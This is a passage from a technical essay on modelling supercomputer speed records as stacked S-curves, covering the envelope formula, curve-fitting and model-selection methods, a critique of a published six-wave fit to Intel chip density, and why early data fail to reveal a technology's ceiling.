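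### What makes the next technology arrive on time

Technology jumping explains why companies adopt a better technology once it exists, but not why one should be ready just as the old one reaches its limits.

Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, gives reasons to doubt that it will be. He describes progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. After a breakthrough, research brings large gains at first and then smaller ones, until the field reaches the next barrier. He argues that breakthroughs are not random, but that their exact timing is very hard to predict. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that accurate navigation required a clock that would keep time on a moving ship. Despite strong and widely recognised demand, the solution, a spring-wound chronometer, had to wait for good spring steel, which Benjamin Huntsman's crucible process made possible in the 1740s.

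When the pieces are in place, though, several people tend to see the opportunity at once. Ayres gives the example of the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. So a forecaster can often identify the next technology but still be wrong by decades about when it will arrive.

Computing has a better forecasting record than other fields. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, compared long-term forecasts from 1967 with what followed. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. He attributes this to sustained trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. But integrated circuits were already on the market in 1967 and still dominated computing in 2002. The forecasts succeeded within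 one of Kurzweil's generations, so their success is little evidence that the next will arrive on time.

The four groups of machines in the supercomputer records did not arrive at regular intervals. Parallel and vector computers both held the record in 1993, clusters first took it in 2000, and accelerated machines first took it in 2008. No clearly new group has appeared in the eighteen years since, yet the record has risen about 2,100-fold. Buyers also moved away from vector machines well before their speed levelled off. Denning and Lewis expected energy efficiency to keep growing exponentially for at least several more decades, but in the record machines it has stalled since 2022.

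New technologies can also bring faster progress than the old trend would suggest. Muir, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *The real cost of sequencing* that the cost of reading DNA roughly followed Moore's law until 2008. New sequencing methods then cut the price of a personal genome from $340,000 to $4,200 by 2015, halving it about every 1.1 years.

This evidence does not show that waves must be evenly spaced or equal in size. Computing's steady growth may be due more to the number of rival designs in development at any one time, which makes a long gap between waves less likely. Even spacing is still a useful assumption, because it gives a simple formula for long-run growth.

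### The formula and its envelope

As a formula, the stacked model is

y(t) = Σ L_i / (1 + exp(−k_i(t − t_i)))

Here Σ means the sum over all waves, and wave i has ceiling L_i, rate k_i and midpoint t_i. The sum only approximates the record speed, because one machine holds the record and its speed does not include that of machines built on rival technologies. The error is small when one wave is much larger than the others. Where two waves cross, the sum is twice the speed of either, a difference equal to 1.6 years of growth at the pace since 2005.

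Now suppose that the waves are regular. Each ceiling is r times the one before, the midpoints are T years apart, and every wave has the same rate k:

L_i = L_0 × r^i and t_i = t_0 + iT

Move the date forward by T years. Wave i is now exactly as far from its midpoint as wave i − 1 was before the move, and its ceiling is r times as high. Every term in the new sum is therefore r times a term in the old one, and so is the total:

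y(t + T) = r × y(t)

Speed multiplies by r every T years, so its long-run growth rate g and doubling time are

g = ln(r)/T

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln(r)

The total can grow faster or slower within each period of T years, but the pattern repeats every period. The rate k does not appear in the result because it affects the shape of the path but not its average slope.

The result is exact only for an infinite stack of S-curves. The total of a real stack levels off just above the ceiling of its last known curve.

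There is one condition on k: it must exceed g. A new wave starts out as a negligible part of the total and later dominates it, so it has to grow faster than the total does. The sum shows the same thing. Long before its midpoint, a wave i steps ahead contributes about

L_0 × r^i × exp(−kiT) × exp(k(t − t_0))

Each future technology contributes r × exp(−kT) times as much to today's speed as the one before it. If k is greater than ln(r)/T, this factor is below one and the contributions of later technologies shrink toward zero. If k is smaller, the contributions grow and the sum is infinite.

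Hetman's drawing method leads to the same condition. The envelope touches a wave where both have the same slope on a logarithmic chart. A logistic wave's growth rate, k(1 − y/L), equals the envelope's growth rate, g, when the wave has reached a share 1 − g/k of its ceiling. If k is below g, there is no such point, because the wave grows more slowly than the envelope from the start.

### Later waves or smaller ones

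The table gives the doubling time for a few regular stacks, with the rate that k must exceed.

| Ceiling ratio r | Years between midpoints T | Doubling time, years | k must exceed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.23 |

Kurzweil's century fits this scheme with T = 20 years and r ≈ 630, since 630^5 is about 10^14. Computer storage has had smaller and more frequent waves. Muir and colleagues attribute the near-yearly doubling of hard-drive density over 25 years to five successive technologies. If those technologies were evenly spaced, each had a ceiling about 32 times its predecessor's.

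Growth can slow because waves arrive less often or because each one raises the ceiling less. The record's doubling time lengthened from about 1.0 year before 2005 to 1.6 years afterwards. If waves had been raising the ceiling 1,000-fold every ten years, the slowdown could mean that they now come every sixteen years, or that they still come every ten years but raise the ceiling only 76-fold. If the ratio keeps shrinking, from 1,000 to 100 and then to 10, the envelope bends over as Hetman expected, even though every technology still arrives on schedule.

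The two explanations give the same average growth but different plateaus. With k at 1.5, the stack with a sixteen-year spacing takes about ten years to climb from 90 percent of one ceiling to twice that ceiling, while the stack with a ten-year spacing takes a little under six. The slowest doubling in the record series, which is also the latest, took four years, from Frontier to LineShine. Neither stack fits the record well at such a high k, so the waves are probably either more gradual or more frequent than these.

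The table shows how much k matters when r = 1,000 and T = 10. It gives the average doubling time in each quarter of one period of the stack, from the midpoint of one wave to the midpoint of the next.

| Years after a midpoint | Doubling time with k = 1.0 | Doubling time with k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 5 to 7.5 | 0.75 years | 0.63 years |
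| 7.5 to 10 | 0.90 years | 0.57 years |

Both columns average one doubling a year. When k is 1.0, the growth curve has only gentle waves, which scatter in the records could easily hide. The waves become distinct steps when k is 1.5, and a forecaster who measured the trend halfway through a period would badly misjudge it.

Lower values of k make the line straighter but the model less believable. At k = 0.8, about half the total at any wave's midpoint comes from technologies that won't reach their own midpoints for at least ten years, but record machines don't get half their speed from technologies at such an early stage.

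### Adding levels or adding logarithms

The formula above adds speeds, or levels. A modeller can instead add S-curves to the logarithm of speed:

ln y(t) = ln y_0 + Σ ln(m_i) / (1 + exp(−k_i(t − t_i)))

Here y_0 is the starting speed, and wave i eventually multiplies speed by a fixed factor m_i. In a stack of logarithms, a new technology improves whatever machines already exist, whereas in a stack of levels it replaces the old technology.

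Supercomputers offer examples of both. Parallel machines owed little to the speed of the vector machines they replaced, which fits a stack of levels. Gains inside a processor, by contrast, multiply. From the K computer to LineShine, the number of cores per processor rose 38-fold, operations per cycle rose 16-fold and the clock slowed by 22 percent, making each processor about 470 times as fast. Clock speed was an earlier wave. It rose from 5 MHz in IBM's personal computer of 1981 to 2 GHz in 2000, then levelled off at around 3.5 GHz, about 700 times its 1981 speed. The gains from multicore chips multiplied this earlier gain.

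On a logarithmic chart, the total in a stack of levels flattens as each wave matures and turns sharply upward where the next wave overtakes it. In a stack of logarithms, each wave keeps its S shape there, so the total looks like a staircase with rounded steps. Growth within each step starts slowly, is fastest at the midpoint and tails off symmetrically.

Theories of technological progress disagree about whether the S-curves should be added in levels or in logarithms. In Ayres's life cycle, returns to research are highest just after a breakthrough, which matches a logistic curve in levels, where percentage growth is fastest at the start. Muir and colleagues describe slow development, then exponential expansion, then maturity. Percentage growth starts slowly only when the curves are added in logarithms. Muir and colleagues call the combined trend a "superposition", which could mean either kind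 of sum.

The choice of scale matters most for estimating how much further a technology can improve. At the midpoint of a wave in levels, speed is half its ceiling, so one doubling remains. At the midpoint of a wave in logarithms with m = 1,000, the technology has multiplied speed by about 32 and will do so again, so five doublings remain. The claim that accelerators are "halfway up their S-curve" is therefore hard to interpret unless the modeller specifies the scale.

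Regular waves give the same long-run growth in both versions, with m in place of r. But the logarithmic version has no minimum k, because each wave contributes only a fixed factor, so no future wave can dominate the present value. Slower waves overlap more and make the line smoother.

### Asymmetric curves and the number of parameters

The waves do not have to be logistic. The formula for the Gompertz curve, the lopsided alternative, is

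y(t) = L × exp(−a × exp(−bt))

Here a sets the curve's position in time and b its rate. The curve climbs fastest in absolute terms at 37 percent of its ceiling, so speed can still rise 2.7-fold from that point, compared with twofold for a logistic curve. Its relative growth rate is b × ln(L/y), which falls steadily as the curve nears its ceiling, so a Gompertz wave has no straight early section on a logarithmic chart. The envelope result still holds for a regular stack of these curves, because the proof relies only on shifting the waves in time, not on their shape. The lower limit on the rate disappears, because a Gompertz curve shrinks so quickly towards the past that the contributions of waves far in the future always approach zero.

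The Richards curve, a generalised logistic, has a fourth parameter that allows the point of fastest growth to be fitted to the data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes tests in which the Gompertz curve forecast fuel-cell patents better than the logistic, and the Richards curve did best for one welding technology but not for another. It also describes an alternative to smooth curves, the "step and wait" model proposed by Sood and colleagues (2012). They compared it with several growth curves on 25 technologies, holding back the last five years of data. Their model had the lowest prediction error, which counts against assuming that progress within a technology is smooth.

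Each extra wave adds parameters to estimate from the data. A stack of n logistic curves has 3n parameters if it adds levels and 3n + 1 if it adds logarithms, because the second version needs a starting speed. Four waves, one for each group of supercomputers, take 12 or 13 parameters, or 16 with Richards curves in levels, and the record series has only 22 machines. A plain exponential has two parameters, and a segmented exponential adds two for each break. Burg and Ausubel faced a similar choice about how many waves to allow when they fitted them to the density of transistors on chips.

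However many waves it contains, a regular stack needs only five parameters: the first ceiling, the first midpoint, k, r and T. Five are enough only if the technologies arrive at equal intervals and each raises the ceiling by the same factor.

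## Fitting the curves to the records

A computer fits a stacked model by searching for the parameter values that bring the curve closest to the performance of the 22 record machines. This search is routine, but it is harder to choose the number of waves and to judge how far to trust the result.

### The search for the best curve

The modeller first takes the logarithm of every speed, so that an error of a factor of two counts the same in 1993 as in 2026. A fit to raw speeds would depend mostly on the last few machines and very little on those of the 1990s, because a 10 percent error on LineShine is 220 petaFLOP/s, more than the full speed of any record machine before Fugaku.

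Using the dates of the technologies as a guide, the modeller then picks the number of waves and gives each one starting values. A reasonable starting ceiling is a little above the performance of the wave's fastest machine, and the starting midpoint is the date when the wave's machines reached half that ceiling. The wave's early machines give the starting growth rate k, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling grows at the rate k. For example, the performance of vector machines doubled about every year, which gives a starting k of 0.7 per year.

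Next, the computer adjusts all the parameters to make the sum of squared errors, S, as small as possible:

S = Σ (ln y_j − ln ŷ(t_j))²

Here y_j is the speed of machine j, and ŷ(t_j) is the speed the model predicts for its date. A common method for minimizing S is the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect each predicted speed, then moves to the parameter values that would minimize S if those effects stayed constant. If S rises instead, the program tries a shorter step, in a direction closer to the one in which S falls fastest. *Confidence Intervals*, a guide to a model-fitting app, suggests using the logarithms of parameters that may range widely. This suits the ceilings, which differ by a factor of tens of thousands between vector and accelerated machines.

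The search stops at a local minimum of S, which may not be the lowest one. For instance, a wave can end up fitting the Earth Simulator alone and stay there because every small change makes the fit worse. The modeller therefore repeats the search from hundreds of random starting points and keeps the run with the lowest S. Runs with nearly the same S are also worth keeping, because if their ceilings are very different, the records do not determine the ceilings.

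### Choosing the number of waves

An extra wave can never make the best fit worse, because the program can always shrink it to nothing. S alone would therefore favour as many waves as the modeller allows. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for each parameter. Two common versions are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2p

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

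Here n is the number of machines and p is the number of parameters. A lower score is better, and only differences between scores matter. With 22 machines, a new wave with three parameters must cut S by 24 percent to improve the AIC and by 34 percent to improve the BIC. When n is small compared with p, statisticians use a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the AIC.

The table shows these formulas applied to three simple models of the 22 machines, using each machine's first record score. June counts as 0.5 of a year and November as 0.9. The segmented exponential breaks in June 2013 because *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) found that growth on the TOP500 slowed that year but stayed exponential afterwards.

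| Model | p | S | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 13.74 | −6.4 | −5.7 | −4.2 |
| One logistic curve, ceiling 2.5 exaFLOP/s | 3 | 4.54 | −28.7 | −27.4 | −25.4 |
| Segmented exponential | 4 | 2.52 | −39.7 | −37.3 | −35.3 |

The segmented exponential scores best on all three criteria, even with the break date counted as a parameter. Speed doubles every 1.1 years before the break and every 1.9 years after it. The curve typically differs from a machine's actual speed by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2.2 for the plain exponential.

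The single logistic curve also beats the exponential by a wide margin, although its ceiling is hard to believe, since xAI's unlisted machine could probably have exceeded it in 2024. The curve has a good AIC because it bends as the records do, so the score is evidence for the bend but can't show whether the ceiling is right.

A stack of four waves would need an S of 1.22 to match the segmented exponential on AIC, 0.82 on BIC, or 0.28 on AICc. An S of 0.28 means predicting a typical machine's performance to within about 12 percent. A smooth curve is unlikely to fit that closely, because the K computer was more than three times as fast as the record holder of seven months earlier. To beat the segmented exponential, the stack will have to use fewer waves or share parameters between them.

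### Why records are awkward data

These criteria assume that the errors are independent, equally large on average, and as likely to be high as low. Records violate all three assumptions to some degree.

The series includes only machines that beat the previous record, so it can only rise. An exceptionally fast machine, such as the Earth Simulator, sets a higher speed that later machines must beat to be included. The data therefore omit the slower machines built while it held the record, although these would have shown how fast a typical large machine was.

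Records also arrive irregularly. Seven of the 22 machines first took the record between June 2008 and June 2013, and only six have done so since. Least squares gives every machine the same weight, so those five years influence the curve more than the following thirteen. Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* (2026) has 33 evenly spaced yearly points, but the extra points mostly repeat the same machines. If the typical errors stay the same, the gap in n ln(S/n) between any two curves grows by half, even though the yearly series adds no new machines.

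Neighbouring errors can also be related. The first seven machines lie below the plain exponential line, the eight from Roadrunner to TaihuLight lie above it, and the last five lie below it again. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this pattern as the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring errors, divided by the sum of the squared errors. It is close to 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and close to 0 when they go in the same direction. It is 0.5 for the plain exponential and 2.2 for the segmented exponential, so most of the pattern came from fitting a straight line to a series that bends.

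A random walk could produce such a pattern without any waves. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a model by Farmer and Lafond (2016) in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the series can stay above or below its long-run trend for years. Fitting S-curves to such a series will produce apparent waves. A low AIC for a stack of waves is therefore weak evidence of real waves unless the modeller also fits a random walk for comparison.

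### Resampling

The bootstrap refits the model to artificial data to estimate how far the best-fit value of each parameter could be wrong. In the simplest version, the modeller draws 22 machines at random from the 22 in the series, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the fitted values for each parameter, such as the midpoint, serves as its confidence interval. Anders Sandberg used resampled data for supercomputer forecasts in 2014.

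The simple version works badly for stacked S-curves. Only two of the record holders are vector machines, and about 12 percent of the random samples contain neither. In those samples, the vector wave has no data, so the program can put its curve anywhere.

A modeller can instead keep every machine and its date, and shuffle the fitted curve's errors among them. Shuffling the errors in blocks of neighbours preserves runs of high or low values. A more faithful method is to simulate how the records came about. The modeller generates speeds for many imaginary machines, including ones too slow to set a record, keeps only those that beat all earlier ones, and fits the model to the result. This requires an assumption about how often builders finish large machines, but it reproduces the record rule and the irregular gaps between records.

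All these methods measure uncertainty within one model. If every round fits four logistic waves, the intervals don't account for the possibility that there were three, or that growth followed a segmented exponential.

### Six waves in Intel's chips

No one appears to have published a stack of S-curves fitted to the TOP500 records. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* found 25 studies from 1990 to 2022 that extrapolated trends and checked them against held-out data, but none is about supercomputers. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) fits a single modified growth curve to the combined speed of all 500 machines.

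The closest published fit is by Burg and Ausubel (2021), who studied the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip from 1959 to 2013 in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*. They used the densest chip of each year, taking early figures from Fairchild Semiconductor and later ones from Intel. They chose density because chip area had also doubled every 8.3 years, so a count of transistors per chip overstates how fast transistors shrank.

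Three models were fitted to the records. The first, a segmented exponential, had a doubling time of 17 months until 1973 and 33 months afterwards. It underestimated the performance of every chip since 1999, and its errors were strongly correlated from year to year. The second was a stack of two logistic waves with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and the third was a stack of six. The AICc, for which lower is better, was −26 for the segmented exponential, −40 for two waves and −46 for six.

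A program written for the paper found starting values for the waves by searching for three points in a row with fast growth, followed by a flat stretch of at least four years. The end of each flat stretch gave a ceiling, and the slope before the stretch gave a rate. A second program confirmed the peaks in growth. A genetic algorithm in the Loglet Lab software then refined the values. It generated many random sets of parameters, kept the ones that best fitted the logarithms of density and searched again near them. The bootstrap supplied confidence intervals, and the paper cites the statistics package R for its tests on the errors.

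| Wave | Midpoint | Years from 10 to 90 percent of ceiling | Ceiling, transistors per mm² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | Planar transistor |
| B | 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | Metal-oxide (MOS) transistor |
| C | 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | Silicon gate |
| D | 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | Short-channel MOS (implied) |
| E | 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | Intel's 80486 design |
| F | 2008 | 9.5 | 8.9 million | Deep-ultraviolet lithography |

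According to Burg and Ausubel, density in each wave rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. On average the ceiling rose 14-fold every 8.4 years, a doubling time of 2.2 years. The fitted rates run from 0.46 to 0.90 per year. All exceed 0.31, the minimum for a regular stack with this ratio and spacing, so they are at least consistent with the theory of stacked waves.

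The evidence for six separate waves is weaker than it looks. The search program was designed to find flat stretches, "giving preference to steady states", so unsurprisingly every wave ends in one. The flat years may also reflect Intel's product schedule. As Burg and Ausubel point out, a company that has paid for a new production line will sell chips from it for several years. A series from one company also cannot show whether a rival was ahead during those years.

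The technologies do not match the dates well either. Intel released the 80486 in 1989, ten years before the midpoint of the wave Burg and Ausubel link to it. Short-channel MOS dates from 1977, while wave D has its midpoint in 1991. Every decade has several important inventions, so a modeller can find one to match almost any wave.

Six waves also take 18 parameters, and the series has at most 55 points. AICc is meant to allow for this, but the published scores don't agree with the published errors. The typical error fell from 0.034 with two waves to 0.008 with six. With 55 points, the usual formula gives an AICc improvement of nearly 120, but the paper reports 6. The two statistics may rest on different definitions, or one of them may be wrong. The paper also misprints the logarithm of wave F's ceiling as 9.95, with a confidence interval of 6.9 to 7.0, so the table above assumes that 6.95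 was meant. It mistakenly defines a flat stretch by a doubling time of half a year or less, which would be very rapid growth.

The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. They allow only a year either way for each midpoint and a tenth of a year for each wave's duration. Burg and Ausubel report that a test for correlated errors counts against the exponential model, but they give no such result for the waves. If the waves' errors are also correlated, an ordinary bootstrap understates the uncertainty.

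Burg and Ausubel also drew one larger logistic curve through the midpoints of the six waves, in what they call a speculative leap. On this curve, density levels off after one or two more waves. Enough time has passed since then for one more. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, about 11 times the density of wave F's ceiling. That increase is close to the size of an average wave, but another company makes the chip, and one data point cannot show whether growth came in a step.

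### Letting history choose the number of waves

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) chose the number of waves from the history of AI instead of using the AIC. Their data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They used three logistic waves for the total because histories of AI usually describe three booms with slumps between them. They used two for systems from industry because companies took little part in the first boom.

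Jin and colleagues fitted the waves with the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm and compared them with other models. The three waves had an AIC of 168.6, far below the 371.1 of a single logistic curve and the 443.7 of an exponential. But a log-periodic power law, a formula for growth with oscillations, scored 168.9, effectively a tie. They did not try two or four waves on the total, so three may not be the right number.

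Choosing the number of waves in advance prevents the modeller from adding more to fit noise, but the difficulty then lies in deciding how to divide the history into waves. For supercomputers, the four groups of machines would give four waves, and the dispute over where LineShine belongs would affect the model.

The AI fit has other weaknesses that a fit to supercomputer records could share. Jin and colleagues fitted raw counts, so the recent boom dominates the fit. Its fitted ceiling is 1,665 systems, compared with 15 for the first wave. A cumulative count can never fall, and each value includes all the earlier ones, so a close fit is easy to get. The last wave's fitted midpoint is in 2024, a year after the data end, so its ceiling is poorly determined.

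The formula for the confidence bands is adapted from the one for a straight line and has no term for uncertainty in the ceiling or the midpoint. With the reported errors, the band for 2040 extends less than two systems above or below a total of about 1,700. Refitting the waves to resampled data would at least have let the ceiling vary.

### A fit by hand

One logistic wave is simple enough to fit without special software if the modeller assumes a ceiling. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

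ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − t0)

The left side can be calculated from a machine's speed and the assumed ceiling. Plotted against time, it should form a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at the midpoint t0.

As an example, the table shows the calculation for the six GPU and coprocessor machines from Tianhe-1A to El Capitan, with ceilings of 2 and 20 exaFLOP/s. It omits Roadrunner and LineShine because their classification is disputed. The last two columns give each machine's actual speed divided by its fitted speed.

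| Machine | Date | Rmax, petaFLOP/s | ln(y/(L − y)), L = 2 exa | ln(y/(L − y)), L = 20 exa | Actual ÷ fitted, L = 2 exa | Actual ÷ fitted, L = 20 exa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | 2010.9 | 2.57 | −6.66 | −8.96 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Titan | 2012.9 | 17.59 | −4.72 | −7.04 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013.5 | 33.86 | −4.06 | −6.38 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Summit | 2018.5 | 122.3 | −2.73 | −5.09 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
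| Frontier | 2022.5 | 1,102 | 0.20 | −2.84 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| El Capitan | 2024.9 | 1,742 | 1.91 | −2.35 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

A ruler gives a fair estimate of each line, and least squares gives an exact one. Writing z for the transformed speeds, and using bars for averages, the formulas are

k = Σ(t − t̄)(z − z̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

t0 = t̄ − z̄/k

The average date is 2017.2, and the denominator of k is 160.9. For a ceiling of 2 exaFLOP/s, the numerator is 89.5, so k is 0.56 per year. The average z is −2.68, which puts the midpoint in early 2022. For a ceiling of 20 exaFLOP/s, the numerator is 70.5, k is 0.44 per year, and the midpoint is in mid-2029.

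The two curves fit about equally well. S, calculated from the logarithm of speed, is 1.29 for the curve with the lower ceiling and 1.30 for the one with the higher ceiling, and both typically differ from a machine's recorded speed by a factor of 1.6. But accelerators passed their midpoint more than four years ago on the lower curve, and will reach it in about three years on the higher one. For June 2030, the lower curve gives 2.0 exaFLOP/s and the higher one 11.9.

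Comparing the errors in z instead would have favoured the higher ceiling, with a sum of 1.33 against 1.50 for the lower one. The transformation exaggerates small differences near the ceiling. For example, El Capitan's new score in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) was 4 percent above its first one. With a ceiling of 2 exaFLOP/s, that raises z by 0.34, as much as a 40 percent increase would for a machine far below the ceiling. The hand method is therefore best used to find starting values, which a program can refine by minimising S directly.

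If the ceiling is fixed, leaving out any one of the six machines, a simple form of resampling, moves the midpoint by no more than about a year. Raising the ceiling from 2 to 20 exaFLOP/s moves it by more than seven years. Resampling with a fixed ceiling can therefore make the midpoint look precise even though it depends mainly on the ceiling chosen.

A plain exponential fitted to the same six machines has an S of 1.35. It has one parameter fewer than a logistic curve with a fitted ceiling, so its AIC is better than that of either curve. These machines alone give no statistical reason to assume a ceiling.

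Adding the two disputed machines, Roadrunner and LineShine, changes that. LineShine's 2.198 exaFLOP/s rules out a ceiling of 2 but is only about half of what the curve with a ceiling of 20 gives for June 2026. With both machines included, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 3 exaFLOP/s has an S of 1.27, compared with 2.09 for an exponential. The logistic curve has the better AIC (−8.7 against −6.7), but the exponential has the better AICc (−4.3 against −2.7). Whether accelerators appear to be levelling off therefore depends on how the modeller classifies the two machines and whether they use AIC or AICc.

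## Testing whether the fit predicts

A close fit shows that a curve can follow the records a modeller already has. To test whether it can forecast, the modeller has to run a hindcast, which means fitting the curve to only the earlier records and comparing its forecast with the later ones. S-curves tend to fail this test for a mathematical reason that affects every wave in a stack.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

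Sandberg and colleagues write the growth of any S-curve as

dy/dt = k × H(y) × y

Here k is the growth rate far below the ceiling L, and H(y) is the damping term, which falls from 1 when y is near zero to 0 at the ceiling. For the logistic curve, H(y) is 1 − y/L. Because L appears only in the damping term, which stays close to 1 while y is small, early data give a nearly direct estimate of k but very little information about L.

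The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its initial exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so at 10 percent of its ceiling it is only 10 percent below the exponential. Even the segmented exponential, the best of the simple fits to the records, typically misses a machine's speed by a factor of 1.4. A logistic curve does not fall that far below its exponential until it reaches 29 percent of its ceiling.

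Perfect data would not always help. Sandberg and colleagues consider S-curves with the damping term

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling, where damping begins. Two such curves with the same start and the same k, one with a ceiling of 5 exaFLOP/s and the other with a ceiling of 500, are therefore identical up to 2.5 exaFLOP/s, which is faster than any machine on the TOP500. No number of error-free measurements below that speed would be enough to distinguish them. Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when different parameter values would produce the same data.

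The logistic curve is identifiable in principle, because three exact values determine its three parameters. But this works only if damping grows in proportion to y, which early data cannot confirm. Sandberg and colleagues warn that choosing an identifiable curve in such a case gives only "spurious certainty". Their example is the spread of new products, where the first buyers are enthusiasts. If everyone else behaves differently, data on the enthusiasts contain no information about how many people will eventually buy.

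Later data constrain the ceiling L better than the growth rate k. Suppose a logistic curve starts at a known speed far below L. Raising L by 1 percent then raises the speed y at any later time by about y/L percent, which is 0.05 percent at a twentieth of the ceiling and 0.9 percent at nine-tenths. The effect of a small change in k is proportional to t × (1 − y/L), where t is the time since the start, so it fades as the curve levels off. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis of a growth model by Daly and colleagues (2018), which also found that data from before the midpoint determine k but not L, and that the reverse is true after the midpoint.

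A modeller therefore needs records from both halves of a wave. In a stack of S-curves, the second half may never appear in the record series, because a new technology can take the record while the old one is still improving, as happened with vector machines.

### Ceilings that follow the latest record

Sandberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated epidemic. They repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative number of cases as the outbreak went on. Until the true midpoint, at about day 20, the fitted midpoint stayed close to the day of the forecast, so each forecast showed the epidemic about to slow down. In another simulation, they split the population into groups of 10 and 90 percent with different immunity and incubation periods. Two outbreaks with different values for these parameters looked the same for 18 days and then diverged widely.

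Supercomputer records behave much like the first simulation. For three records at equal intervals, with x standing for 1/y, the ceiling of the logistic curve that passes through all three is given by

1/L = (x1 × x3 − x2²) / (x1 + x3 − 2 × x2)

The table applies this formula to the records on three June lists ten years apart.

| June lists used | Latest record, petaFLOP/s | Ceiling, petaFLOP/s | Midpoint | First record above the ceiling |
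|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, 2006, 2016 | 93 | 128 | 2015 | Summit, November 2018 |
| 1998, 2008, 2018 | 122 | 144 | 2015 | Summit, June 2019 |
| 2000, 2010, 2020 | 416 | 609 | 2019 | Frontier, June 2022 |
| 2002, 2012, 2022 | 1,102 | 1,288 | 2019 | El Capitan, November 2024 |
| 2004, 2014, 2024 | 1,206 | 1,251 | 2019 | El Capitan, November 2024 |
| 2006, 2016, 2026 | 2,198 | 2,353 | 2021 | None yet |

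Every ceiling is less than 50 percent above the latest record, and later machines exceeded the first five within two and a half years. In 2014 the formula gave no ceiling, because growth had been faster in the second decade than in the first. The ceiling depends mostly on the last machine. If LineShine had been twice as fast, the final row would show 5.1 exaFLOP/s. A proper fit uses more machines, but the single logistic curve fitted to all 22 also had a ceiling just above LineShine, at 2.5 exaFLOP/s.

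In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured this bias on artificial data. He generated logistic curves with known parameters, added noise and fitted them at different stages, with 10,000 trials for each stage. When the data stopped at 5 percent of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 0.4 times the true value. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the climb, which is about where the bend becomes larger than the scatter in the supercomputer records. The estimated growth rate was nearly right at every stage.

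His fits also show how much the treatment of errors matters. The result above comes from a method that assumes the right kind of noise. Non-linear least squares, which fits the curve directly to the raw values, gave a better median estimate, at 0.7 times the true ceiling. But the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times that ceiling, so a modeller with only one series could easily get an estimate that is far off.

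### What a forecaster can do

The simplest advice from Sandberg and colleagues is not to forecast with S-curves fitted to time series. They accept that businesses and governments can't always wait for better evidence, so they also suggest ways to limit the damage.

The main way to improve an estimate of the ceiling is to use knowledge from outside the series. One simulation estimated the ceiling 500 times, each time from five noisy points in the first half of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when the true rate was supplied. Knowing the rate removed most of the bias, but the individual estimates varied slightly more. For supercomputers, outside knowledge about the ceiling itself would be more useful, such as the power supply of the largest sites or the efficiency of chips already in development.

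Sandberg and colleagues also advise treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, since such estimates tend towards twice the current level. That reading holds if damping builds up at least in proportion to y, but if most of the damping comes early, the estimate is more like an upper bound. They also relay a suggestion from Theodore Modis, a long-time user of S-curves, to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling.

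To correct the bias, Wagenvoort simulates many series with the growth rate and noise estimated from the real one, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and scales up the original estimate to match. When the series had reached 5 percent of the ceiling, this moved the median estimate from 0.4 to about 1 times the true value, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.6 and 1.25. But the correction assumes that the real curve is logistic and that the modeller has chosen the right noise, so it cannot help with curves whose damping starts late.

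The best evidence for S-curve forecasts comes from Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They collected the histories of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that a single asymmetric S-shape describes most of them well. Forecasts that used this regularity were far more accurate than the simulations alone would suggest. They were typically right to within a factor of two, even when they started at 5 percent of the final level and extended decades ahead.

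The result does not carry over easily to supercomputers. All 120 technologies are mature, so the modellers knew that each had levelled off, but nobody knows whether accelerated machines are about to do so. The curves also measure adoption, which is limited by the number of possible users, whereas speed has no comparable limit. Tankwa argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that the main problem with S-curves is usually how people interpret them. Reading an adoption curve as a performance curve would be a mistake of that kind.

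### Waves that have not begun

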